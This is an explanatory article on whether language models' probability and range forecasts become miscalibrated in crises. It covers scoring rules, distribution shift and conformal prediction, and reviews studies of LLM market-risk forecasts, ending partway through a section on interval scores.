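# Do language models' probability judgments get worse in crises and other unusual conditions?

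## What it means for a probability judgment to fail in some conditions

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing, and in doing so learns enough about the world to answer questions. People ask such models how likely a borrower is to default, how many measles cases a state will record next month, or how far a share index could fall, and the models answer with a probability or a range. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey such systems in finance, weather, health, energy and operations. They list reliable probabilities under changed conditions among the needs that research has not yet met.

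Probability forecasts can be right on average and still be predictably too high or too low whenever conditions are unusual, such as in a market panic or near the peak of an epidemic. To look for this, researchers sort forecasts into regimes and check each regime separately. A regime is a stretch of time or a set of cases in which the process producing the outcomes behaves in one characteristic way. Regime-dependent miscalibration is calibration error that differs systematically between regimes, even if the errors cancel on average.

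### Probabilities for yes-or-no events

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events that get a 20% forecast, about 20% happen. Write y = 1 if the event happens, y = 0 if it does not, and p for the stated probability. Perfect calibration then means

P(y = 1 | p = v) = v, for every value v that the forecaster uses.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain why calibration is useful for making decisions. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain counts as a loss of 0.9, the best rule is to carry it whenever the true chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply the same rule to the forecast, and no other rule based on that forecast would do better on average.

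Calibration is a property of a group of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Two forecasters can give a 60% and a 30% chance of rain for the same day and both be calibrated, because each number describes a different group of days. Calibration is also easy to achieve without being useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

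Real forecasters miss perfect calibration by some amount, and the most popular measure of that amount is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts N forecasts into bins by their stated probability. Bin k holds nₖ forecasts with an average of fₖ, and the event happened in a share oₖ of them:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |oₖ − fₖ|

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar forecasts into bins and averages the gap between forecast and observed frequency across them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that ECE can be badly biased and depends on the choice of bins. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 60 of them, the ECE is zero. If the forecasts were instead 60.001% on the rainy days and 59.999% on the dry ones, the ECE would rise to 0.48 with a bin edge at 60%, but stay near zero with a single bin from 55% to 65%.

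The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, and being certain of the wrong outcome gives 1. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) works through a case in which the true probability is 70%. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 90% and 50% both have an expected score of 0.25. The Brier score is proper, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability.

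A single Brier score mixes several things, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out the standard way to take it apart:

expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination is the forecaster's ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the problem, which no forecaster can remove. A worse score in a crisis could come from a change in any of the three terms.

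### Ranges for quantities

For a case count or a price, one probability is not enough. A quantile forecast is a value that the forecaster expects the outcome to stay below with a given probability. If the p90 for next week's cases is 500, the forecaster puts a 90% chance on 500 or fewer:

P(Y ≤ q) = τ, where q is the quantile forecast and τ is its level (0.9 for p90).

Coverage is the matching observed frequency. For T forecasts qₜ with outcomes yₜ, Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023), in *Parity Calibration*, compute it as

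coverage = (1/T) × Σ 1{yₜ ≤ qₜ}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. So coverage is the share of outcomes at or below the stated value, and for a good p90 it should be close to 90%. For a range such as p5 to p95, it is the share of outcomes that land inside.

Coverage ignores how far off the misses are. Pinball loss, which *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) lists under the name quantile score, takes the distance into account:

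pinball loss = (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (q − y)

For a p90, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit below. With a p90 of 100 cases, an outcome of 150 gives a penalty of 45 and an outcome of 50 gives a penalty of 5. Raising the forecast by one unit reduces the penalty by 0.9 when the outcome is above it and adds 0.1 when the outcome is below, so the average penalty is lowest when 10% of outcomes are above the forecast. Although forecasts that are too high get the smaller weight, their penalty has no upper limit, and a p90 a million cases above the outcome gets a penalty of 100,000.

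The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution at once. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast puts on an outcome of x or less:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most x?", added up over every possible x. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that one can also compute it by adding up quantile losses over all levels. The score is in the units of the outcome. If a forecast names the single value 150 and the outcome is 100, the CRPS is 50, the absolute error. A forecast that splits its weight evenly between 100 and 200 scores 25 for any outcome between them.

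Language models usually state a few quantiles instead of a full curve. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, ask for five (p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90) and join them with straight lines to get F. All these scores are proper or close to it. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can still rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data, and Merrill and colleagues found such a case.

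### How errors cancel

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero overall and still be miscalibrated on both calm and crisis days. For example, a model might give a 10% chance of a large market fall on each of 1,000 days. If falls happen on 5% of the 900 calm days and 55% of the 100 crisis days, there are 45 falls on calm days and 55 on crisis days, for a total of 100, or 10% of all days.

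| | Calm (900 days) | Crisis (100 days) | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Observed frequency | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Brier score of the model | 0.0500 | 0.4500 | 0.0900 |
| Brier score with the regime's true rate | 0.0475 | 0.2475 | 0.0675 |
| Avoidable part | 0.0025 | 0.2025 | 0.0225 |

The forecast is 5 points too high on 900 days and 45 points too low on 100, so the errors cancel overall (900 × 5 = 100 × 45). When all the days are scored together, the whole 0.09 therefore counts as uncertainty in the decomposition above, and none as miscalibration. The avoidable 0.2025 on the 100 days shows up only when the days are split by regime.

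The error costs money. Suppose insurance for one day costs 20 and a fall without it costs 100. At a 10% forecast, the expected loss is only 10, so nobody should buy the insurance. Over the 100 crisis days, however, going without it costs about 5,500, while buying it costs 2,000. The umbrella guarantee still holds, because it applies only to people who know nothing beyond the forecast, and anyone who can see that a crisis is under way knows more than that.

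Gopalan and Hu describe a medical version of this problem, in which a risk score works for the general population but fails for a small group of patients with a certain history. The remedy in theory is multicalibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) defines it as calibration on every group in a chosen collection. Regime-dependent miscalibration is a failure of multicalibration in which the groups are regimes, such as crises and normal periods.

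The same work limits the demand to groups that one could have identified from the data at hand. Without that limit, even a perfect forecast can seem wrong. A 50% forecast of heads is perfect for a fair coin, but it seems 50 points too low if we look only at the tosses that landed heads. Defining a "crisis" by the outcome distorts the assessment of any forecaster in the same way, so the regime has to be fixed before the outcome is known. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, define the regime by the previous day's reading of a volatility index, and find ranges for real market data that hold on average but fail under stress.

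### Three ways conditions can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data behind a forecaster's training or tuning and the data it meets in use. Let x stand for the inputs, such as a firm's accounts, and y for the outcome, such as default. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sorts shifts by what changes and what stays fixed:

- Covariate shift: the inputs p(x) change and p(y | x) stays. More firms with heavy debts apply for loans, but a firm with given accounts defaults as often as before.
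- Prior probability shift, or label shift: the base rate p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays. More firms default, but the accounts of defaulting firms look the way they always did.
- Concept shift: the link p(y | x) changes. Banks stop renewing short-term loans, and accounts that used to look safe now precede a default.

A change of inputs alone doesn't hurt a forecaster who is right in every regime, but it does hurt one whose errors cancel across regimes. In the example above, if crisis days rise from 10% to 30% of the total, a fall follows the 10% forecast 20% of the time, even though nothing has changed within either regime. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also recounts a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration can worsen while accuracy is partly maintained.

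A change in the base rate has an exact remedy. Suppose 10% of firms used to default and a model gives one firm 20%. A recession then lifts the base rate to 40%, and the evidence keeps its meaning. The calculation runs in odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence:

1. The old base rate has odds of 10/90 = 1/9, and the new one 40/60 = 2/3, which is six times as high.
2. The old forecast has odds of 20/80 = 1/4.
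3. Six times 1/4 is 3/2, and odds of 3 to 2 mean a probability of 60%.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write the same correction using an operation that multiplies odds, a ⊗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). Here, 0.20 ⊗ 0.90 ⊗ 0.40 = 0.60. Combining 0.20 with 0.90 removes the old base rate and gives 69%, which would be the right forecast if default and survival had started out equally likely. Combining that result with 0.40 applies the new base rate. For the same recession, the correction raises a 5% forecast to 24% and an 80% forecast to 96%, so adding a fixed number of percentage points to every forecast would not work.

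All this assumes that the link between the evidence and the outcome stays the same. Flores and colleagues defend that assumption for many clinical settings, where a disease produces the symptoms and only its prevalence varies. The assumption is less safe in a financial crisis, where falling prices and scarce credit help cause the defaults. If the link changes, no general correction formula is available. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes such shifts as hard to adapt to because the relationship has changed in an unknown way. However, a failed correction does not prove that the link has changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats changed inputs and changed base rates as separate hypotheses, and does not infer a changed link from the failure of one estimated correction.

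### Four claims that often run together

"Models get worse in a crisis" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

*Crises are harder to predict*, so even a perfect forecaster can score worse in them. If daily market moves follow a bell curve and double in size during a crisis, a perfect forecaster doubles the width of its 90% range. The range still contains the outcome 90% of the time, but the forecaster's CRPS is twice as bad. Subtracting the score that the true probabilities would have earned removes this effect. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) can do this because it reruns simulated worlds 1,000 times from the same starting point. If an event happens in a share q of the reruns, a forecast f has an excess Brier score of (f − q)². Real events can't be rerun, so their true probabilities can't be estimated this way.

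*Stated uncertainty does not grow as forecasting gets harder.* If the forecaster in that example keeps the calm-weather range, coverage drops from 90% to about 59%. For a yes-or-no event, the equivalent failure is a stated probability that stays at 10% while the event's frequency rises to 55%. Of the four claims, only this one describes regime-dependent miscalibration in the strict sense. Lee and colleagues caution that low coverage does not prove that a range is too narrow, because the range may be in the wrong place. A 90% range of the correct width covers only about 74% of outcomes if its centre is off by one standard deviation.

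*The model loses to a simple baseline in a crisis.* The usual baseline is a base rate, which is how often such events happen in comparable cases. Losing to it is a separate fault from being miscalibrated. A model that gives 30% on the crisis days above is 25 points too low, but it still easily beats the long-run rate of 10%. Now suppose half the crisis days have a 90% risk and half have a 20% risk. A model that gives 55% on all of them is calibrated within the crisis, but it loses to any simple rule that can tell the two kinds of day apart.

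Failure can mean that *more capable models do worse in those conditions*, which researchers call inverse scaling. Merrill and colleagues test for it by correlating forecast scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single estimate of a model's general ability based on many benchmarks. The correlation compares models with each other but doesn't measure how good any of them is. For example, every model could state ranges that are far too narrow, even if the most capable ones come closest to the truth.

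The main experiments differ in which of these claims they can test. In *Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning*, for example, Asaad, Mohajer Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026) ask a language model for a single number per day and classify a day as turbulent based on that day's own outcome. The forecasts include no stated uncertainty, so this design cannot detect miscalibration.

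| Case | What the forecaster states | Claims the design can test |
|---|---|---|
| Market volatility (Asaad and colleagues) | One number per day | Crises are harder; the model loses to a baseline |
| Statistical market ranges (Han and Lin) | A 90% range, with no language model involved | Uncertainty fails to grow |
| Broken growth, epidemics and prices (Merrill and colleagues) | Five quantiles | More capable models do worse |
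| Simulated worlds (Lee and colleagues) | Probabilities and quantiles | All four, though low coverage may reflect a misplaced range |
| Tournaments and prediction markets | One probability per question | The model loses to a baseline; more capable models do worse; uncertainty fails to grow, if someone sorts the questions by conditions in advance |
| Question answering | An answer with a confidence | Some questions are harder; confidence fails to fall along with accuracy |

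## Language models forecasting market risk in calm and turbulent periods

Researchers have measured how far language models' forecasts miss in turbulent markets and how well calibrated the models are over a whole sample of days or months. None of the studies below reports a language model's calibration separately for calm and turbulent markets.

### Errors on calm and turbulent days

Asaad and colleagues gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, seven days of past returns for the S&P 500 share index, the NASDAQ Composite or the euro-dollar exchange rate. They asked it to forecast the next day's variance, which they measured as the squared daily return. They used the first 70% of each series for training and the last 30% for testing, and counted a test day as turbulent if its squared return reached the 80th percentile of the training data.

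The simplest prompt contains no examples, and the others contain five from a pool of 500. To make each example, the researchers had the model forecast the value for a past day, told it the true value and the size of its error, and had it revise the forecast three times. They tried several ways of picking the five, including at random. Another method, which uses only information from before the forecast, puts more turbulent examples into the prompt if the average squared return over the last three days was high.

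The table gives the average absolute error in units of 0.0001. HAR is a statistical model that forecasts from average variance over the past day, week and month. GJR-GARCH, another statistical model, updates its variance forecast after each day's move and reacts more strongly to falls.

| Method | S&P 500, calm | S&P 500, turbulent | NASDAQ, calm | NASDAQ, turbulent | EUR/USD, calm | EUR/USD, turbulent |
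|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.25 | 4.85 | 0.44 | 6.75 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| GJR-GARCH | 0.72 | 3.76 | 1.21 | 5.01 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| gpt-4o-mini, no examples | 0.87 | 5.09 | 1.37 | 6.13 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| gpt-4o-mini, random examples | 0.65 | 3.12 | 0.92 | 5.31 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| gpt-4o-mini, examples matched to recent volatility | 0.65 | 2.73 | 0.90 | 4.75 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Without examples, the language model's error on the S&P 500 is about six times as large on turbulent days as on calm ones. The ratio is about five for GJR-GARCH and nineteen for HAR, so the increase is not unique to language models. Much of the increase also comes from sorting days by their own outcome. If every day had the same variance, returns followed a bell curve, and a forecaster stated the variance exactly, the fifth of days with the largest moves would still have an average error about 3.5 times that of the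 other days. Asaad and colleagues observe that the forecasts without examples react too little to sudden jumps in volatility. That may be true, but sorting days this way would create the same impression on its own.

On the S&P 500, examples matched to the market regime reduce the error on turbulent days from 5.09 to 2.73. Random examples achieve about five-sixths of that improvement, and about three-fifths of the improvement in the other two markets, so most of the gain comes from having examples at all rather than from matching them. The matched examples don't increase the error on calm days, as they would if they helped only by making the model always forecast high.

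The language model's overall S&P 500 error is 1.14, about 3% lower than the 1.17 for HAR, the best classical method. The paper's introduction gives this reduction as about 27%, but that figure is the gain over GJR-GARCH on turbulent days. The S&P 500 averages also imply that about 23% of days were turbulent for the prompts with examples and 20% for every other method, so the two groups may not cover exactly the same days.

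The results above concern the size of errors, not calibration. A stricter test is possible even for single-number forecasts. *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026) sorts days into regimes by market features such as volatility, trading volume and stress, and counts a forecaster as biased in a regime only if the confidence interval for its average signed error excludes zero.

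### Loss limits from GPT models

Banks usually express market risk as a loss limit. The 1% value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that tomorrow's loss should exceed with a probability of only 1%. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on the days that do exceed such a limit. If r is the return and α the chosen probability,

P(r ≤ −VaR) = α

ES = −(average of r on days when r ≤ −VaR)

A portfolio with a 1% value-at-risk of 3% should lose more than 3% on about one trading day in a hundred. Value-at-risk is therefore a quantile forecast, and counting breaches, the days when losses exceed it, directly tests its coverage. If the portfolio loses 4% on average on those days, its expected shortfall is 4%.

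Pele, Bolovăneanu and colleagues (2025), in *In the Beginning was the Word*, derived both measures from the return forecasts of three generations of OpenAI models rather than asking the models for a risk figure. They wrote the last 30 to 150 daily returns as a string of digits, had the model continue the string 1,024 times, and estimated the limit from the spread of predicted next-day returns. The data cover nine indices of shares, bonds, commodities, clean energy and cryptocurrencies from October 2021 to March 2024. The table shows the range across the nine indices in how often losses exceeded the 1% limit.

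| Model | 30 days of history | 150 days of history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5–1.5% | 0–0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.8–10.4% | 6.4–10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4–8.5% | 5.5–10.5% |

The forecasts were miscalibrated in the strict sense, because losses exceeded the forecast limits on 5% to 11% of days instead of the intended 1%. A GARCH model that looks for structural breaks had breach rates of 0.6% to 2.1% on the same indices. The expected shortfall forecasts from GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also far too small in nearly every case.

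GPT-3.5 seems to do well with 30 days of history because its forecasts of the next day's return lean heavily towards losses. This bias makes the forecasts miss by 4.4 percentage points on average, against about 1 point for GPT-4. With 150 days of history, the average miss grows to 6.7 points, and losses almost never reach the limit.

Part of the newer models' failure comes from the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's output is. A low temperature narrows the spread of the continuations, and the main runs used 0.7. In a separate run on the cryptocurrency index, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut GPT-4's breach rate from 16.4% to 4.6% and GPT-4o's from 16.9% to 6.1%. Both rates were still more than four times the target. Pele and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences made the newer models overconfident, but they did not test this.

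The paper gives no breach rates by period, but one of its tests is indirectly relevant. It checks both the number of breaches and whether a breach makes another more likely the next day, which one would expect if the limit were too loose in turbulent periods. GPT-4 and GPT-4o fail this test on every index, but they would fail it on the number of breaches alone. GPT-3.5 with 30 days of history has a breach rate of 1.5% on the FTSE 100, the index of large British companies. That rate is compatible with a 1% limit (p = 0.23), but GPT-3.5 still fails the joint test (p = 0.01), so the breaches must have been bunched together. However, this is one index out of nine, with about nine breaches, and GPT-3.5 passes on the other eight.

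*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) took a more direct approach and asked GPT-4o for a range. The model received up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock and was asked for one value that next month's return had a 10% chance of falling below and another that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Over roughly 10,000 cases, 76.9% of returns fell inside these 80% ranges. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the same history would have contained 79.0%. In an earlier survey, finance executives gave 80% ranges for the return of the whole market, and only 36% of returns fell inside them.

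So GPT-4o was only slightly overconfident here, although an 80% range is much easier to get right than a 1% limit. The 76.9% is again an average over all conditions, covering 100 stocks in each of 100 randomly chosen months between 1926 and 2023. Stocks tend to fall together in a crash, so the average could be close to 80% even if most of the 100 stocks fell outside their ranges in a few months. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026) does evaluate the years around the 2008 financial crisis separately, but its models forecast the market's phase and the direction and size of the next monthly return, not probabilities.

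### Probabilities of a market fall

Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, tested Jev, a model that reads text or data and returns a probability for a yes-or-no question instead of writing an answer. For each Friday, they asked Jev whether the Nasdaq-100 share index would close lower four weeks later. They scored its forecasts for 88 weeks from January 2025 to September 2026. A separate test suggested that Jev had not learned about this period in training.

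With the week's headlines as input, the average forecast probability of a fall was 48%, while the index fell about 38% of the time. The forecasts stayed between 45% and 54%, even in the week of the US tariff announcement in April 2025. For a fall of more than 10%, Jev's average forecast was 24% with headlines and 16% with price data, although over the long run such a fall follows only about 4% of weeks.

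This is also miscalibration in the strict sense. We would expect forecasts this flat if the miscalibration also differed between calm and turbulent periods, but it is impossible to tell whether it did, because only two of the weeks preceded a fall of more than 10%, and both belonged to the same sell-off. Forecasts that react to market conditions are not necessarily more accurate. A statistical regime-switching model in the same study raised its forecast to 54% after the April crash, just before the market recovered.

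Zając and Dyrek corrected most of the average error by shifting the forecasts, on the odds scale, until their mean matched the index's long-run frequency of falls. Expected calibration error dropped from 0.10 to 0.015. For the larger falls, the average forecast made with headlines dropped from 24% to just under 5%. But the shift moves all forecasts in the same direction, including those just before a crash, so it can't correct errors that differ between calm and turbulent periods.

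An investor following a standard betting rule would have earned 3.1% a year with the raw forecasts and 14.5% with the shifted ones, compared with 15.3% from holding the index. With the raw forecasts, the investor would have stayed almost entirely in cash. Because the market was rising, nearly any change that made the forecasts less pessimistic would have increased the return.

### Carrying a mapping from 2022 into later years

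Another option is to ask a language model for a score and let a statistical formula turn it into a risk forecast. Mohanty (2026), in *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, had an OpenAI model read up to 25 headlines a day and rate their overall importance for US shares from 0 to 100. The formulas start from option prices, which reflect how large a move traders expect, and then add the score:

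log-odds of a large move = log-odds from option prices + a + b × z

variance = variance from option prices × exp(c + d × z)

Here z = (score − 50) / 25, and a large move is one bigger than 90% of the daily moves in the previous five years. Mohanty made both forecasts for two funds, SPY (which follows the S&P 500) and QQQ (which follows the Nasdaq-100). Each fund has its own b and d, making four weights on the news. Mohanty fitted these weights on 250 days of 2022 and did not allow them to be negative, reasoning that more important news should not mean less risk. The test covered 856 days from January 2023 to June 2026.

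All four weights came out at zero, so the 856 later scores could not change any forecast, and the planned test could not measure whether the scores were any good. Mohanty then refitted the weights on the same 2022 data without the sign restriction. All four turned negative, and none of the four forecasts improved on option prices alone in the later years. For comparison, Mohanty applied the same procedure to a plain count of relevant headlines. In the table, a positive gain means a lower loss than with option prices alone.

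| Forecast | Weight on the model's score | Gain from the model's score | Gain from a headline count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY, large move | −0.005 | −0.00002 | −0.0079 |
| SPY, variance | −0.159 | −0.0075 | +0.0017 |
| QQQ, large move | −0.094 | −0.0008 | +0.0002 |
| QQQ, variance | −0.178 | −0.0085 | −0.0079 |

After a correction for four comparisons, none of the differences for the model's score is distinguishable from zero. The headline count, which takes almost no resources to produce, is better on SPY variance, the only clear gain in the table. It is worse on SPY large moves and QQQ variance, so it is not a good forecaster overall.

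The negative weights show how a formula fitted to one year can go wrong in another. The weight that best fit 2022 was −0.159, which makes the variance forecast 27% lower on a day with a score of 100 than on a day with a score of 50 and the same option prices. In the later years, higher scores went with slightly larger moves the next day, even after allowing for option prices (a rank correlation of about 0.06). If that relationship is real, the 2022 formula adjusted forecasts for those years in the wrong direction.

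The link between news and risk may have changed. The year 2022 is among the turbulent years in Zając and Dyrek's regime-switching model. From 2023 on, SPY made a large move on only 40 of the 856 days, or 4.7%, compared with about 10% expected if markets had stayed as volatile as in the preceding five years. But the apparent change could also be due to chance, since the sample of 250 days is small and the SPY large-move weight improved the fit by only about a millionth. Either way, a mapping fitted on a single year reflects only that year's market conditions, and good results within the year can't show that it will work in another.

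In this experiment, one language model's reading of the headlines added nothing measurable to what option prices already contained. The prompt may have contributed to that result, since it covered importance over the next one to five trading days while the formula forecast only the next day. The experiment does not show miscalibration, because the model never states a probability. It also does not compare turbulent periods with calm ones, so it does not show that errors are larger in turbulent periods.

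Some practitioners think language models are a poor fit for changing markets. Alexander Denev of the forecasting firm Turnleaf Analytics argues in *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, that the models learn from too much old data and that a model with fewer parameters adapts faster. He says language models made very large errors in his firm's inflation tests, but the article gives no figures, and his firm forecasts with simpler models of its own. Jeff Shen of the asset manager BlackRock says that the company tried language models as forecasters and now focuses more on online learning, in which a model updates as data arrive. BlackRock already compares current markets with past periods across 300 variables and adjusts its models accordingly.

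The experiments support Shen's emphasis on updating more than Denev's emphasis on simplicity. Asaad and colleagues improved a large model's forecasts in turbulent markets by changing the examples in its prompt, without retraining it. Mohanty's formulas had only two fitted parameters each, but they still performed poorly on later data because they were not updated after 2022.

### When many traders use similar models

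A forecasting error by one firm mostly affects that firm, but if many firms make the same error on the same day, they may all sell at once. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for shared behaviour by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained. They then measured how similar the remainders were for each of the 21 pairs of models.

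Pairs of more capable language models had more similar remainders. A statistical model based on each pair's average capability and whether both came from the same company explained 48% of the variation in similarity when capability was measured by a crowd rating of chatbots, and 58% when it was measured by a general-knowledge exam. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from several suppliers may offer less protection than it seems.

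If N traders have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as more traders join. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. With 100 independent traders, the variance would fall to about 0.0002, but with the measured correlation it would stay at about 0.010 even if more traders joined.

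The remainder may not all be correlated error. It includes any reaction to the trend or to analysts' views, and capable models may react alike because that reaction is sensible. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they are less independent than the significance tests assume.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which copies of one language model replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the copies had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value the more of them there were. The researchers then added eight comments per round claiming that the traders' estimate of the value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times its level with random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% to between 42% and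 68%, depending on the model. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions in their input. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the simulation doesn't directly test whether more capable models make markets less stable.

Banks that take their loss limits from the same model can all breach them at once. Suppose 50 banks with similar portfolios use one model to set their 1% value-at-risk, the loss each bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the limits are too cautious on calm days and too loose on turbulent ones, the errors can cancel, leaving each bank's breach rate over the whole period close to 1%. A regulator who checks only that rate will find nothing wrong, even though the breaches bunch on turbulent days and hit all 50 banks together.

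## Statistical forecast ranges that hold on average and fail in market stress

Forecasts made without a language model can also be calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated in a crisis. Han and Lin found this in a standard statistical method that bases the width of each range on the size of its own recent errors. So when a language model's ranges fail in a crisis, the cause may be the general difficulty of forecasting in changing conditions rather than something specific to language models.

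Han and Lin made daily forecasts for 11 exchange-traded funds, which hold shares, bonds or gold, and for 50 large US stocks. The test period, January 2012 to December 2025, has 3,520 trading days. They counted 156 of these days as stressed because the VIX, an index of how volatile option traders expect US shares to be, had closed at 30 or above the day before.

### How the method builds its intervals

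The forecasts are for the next day's price swing, which is the logarithm of the day's highest price divided by its lowest. A swing of 0.02 means that the high is about 2% above the low. Each day, the method produces a 90% interval for the next swing in four steps:

1. The HAR regression from the previous section forecasts the swing, using past swings instead of past variances.
2. A store holds the 250 latest forecast errors, ignoring their sign. When a new error comes in, the oldest one drops out.
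3. The stored errors determine a cutoff, q. If α is the share of outcomes that the interval may miss, q is the smallest value that is at least as large as (1 − α) × 251 of the stored errors. For α = 0.10, this is the 226th smallest of the 250. The interval runs from the forecast minus q to the forecast plus q, but never goes below zero.
4. After the outcome, α changes slightly before the next forecast.

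The rule for the last step is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + 0.005 × (0.10 − mₜ)

where mₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers α by 0.0045, which widens later intervals, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore offsets nine hits, and α stays level only if 10% of the intervals miss. The rule also keeps α between 0.001 and 0.30.

Turning past errors into intervals in this way is called conformal prediction, and the version that adjusts α after each outcome is adaptive conformal inference. Adding up the updates over T days shows why its average comes out right:

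share of misses = 0.10 − (final α − starting α) / (0.005 × T)

Over 3,520 days, the last term is at most 0.2 / 17.6, or about 1 percentage point, because α starts at 0.10 and can't exceed 0.30. This assumes α never hits its limits. The method therefore produces overall coverage close to 90% almost automatically, so that coverage is very weak evidence of how well the intervals work on any particular kind of day.

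### Coverage on calm and stressed days

The table shows the results for the 11 funds.

| VIX on the previous day | Days | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 2,634 | 91.6% | 0.0152 |
| 20 to 30 | 730 | 87.5% | 0.0221 |
| 30 or above | 156 | 75.8% | 0.0261 |

Coverage on the 3,364 days that were not stressed is 90.7%, and the two groups average out to the target:

(156 × 0.758 + 3,364 × 0.907) / 3,520 = 0.900

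On stressed days, the intervals miss about 24% of outcomes instead of 10%. The pattern is nearly the same for individual stocks, where the intervals cover 77.6% of outcomes on stressed days, 90.6% on other days and 90.0% overall.

Stressed days come in clusters, and the funds tend to swing together, so the results contain much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. To allow for this, Han and Lin resampled the calendar 5,000 times in blocks of 20 consecutive trading days. Coverage for the funds is 14.9 percentage points lower on stressed days than on other days (95% interval 3.8 to 27.8). For the stocks, it is 13.0 points lower (95% interval 3.2 to 24.4). Coverage clearly drops under stress, but the size of the drop is uncertain, largely because only 13 stress episodes began in the whole period. The stocks went through the same 13 episodes, so they are not an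 independent second test.

### Why the intervals are too narrow in a crisis

The intervals are about 70% wider under stress than on days when the VIX is below 20, but they are still too narrow. In a comparison that used every available error from earlier stressed days, the average width was 0.0423 instead of 0.0261, and coverage reached 90.1%.

Han and Lin attribute this failure to the size of the store, which holds errors from about one year of trading days. If markets stay calm for longer than that, the store has no errors left from the last crisis when the next one starts, so the method sets the width of its intervals from calm days alone.

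But only three of the 12 episodes that followed an earlier one in the test period began with no stressed errors in the store. On average, about 10% of the stored errors (24 of 250) came from stressed days. The cutoff is the 226th smallest error, so exactly 24 errors are larger. Even if those 24 are the stressed errors, the cutoff still comes from a calmer day.

The daily update to α is too slow to make up for this. Five misses in a row lower α from 10% to 7.75%, which moves the cutoff only from the 226th to the 232nd smallest error. However low α goes, the cutoff can't be larger than the largest stored error. The update does help somewhat. Coverage for the funds on stressed days was 75.8% with the update and 69.9% with α fixed at 10%.

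The intervals could also be in the wrong place because the point forecast reacts too slowly. Han and Lin added the previous day's VIX to the regression to check this. Coverage on stressed days stayed about the same, at 74.6%, so leaving the VIX out of the point forecast was not the problem.

### Keeping errors from earlier crises

The repair that Han and Lin tested still stores 250 errors, but half of the space is for older ones. The latest 125 errors stay in a queue as before. When an error leaves the queue, it goes to one of three banks, depending on whether the VIX was low, medium or high when the forecast was made. Each bank keeps a random sample of its errors, and the high-VIX bank holds up to 48. On a stressed day, the method calculates its cutoff from the 125 recent errors and the 48 in the high-VIX bank. When a new episode began, the errors from the bank were typically more than 11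 years old.

Wider intervals always cover more outcomes, so a fair comparison has to charge for width. The interval score does this. For a 90% interval from l to u,

interval score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

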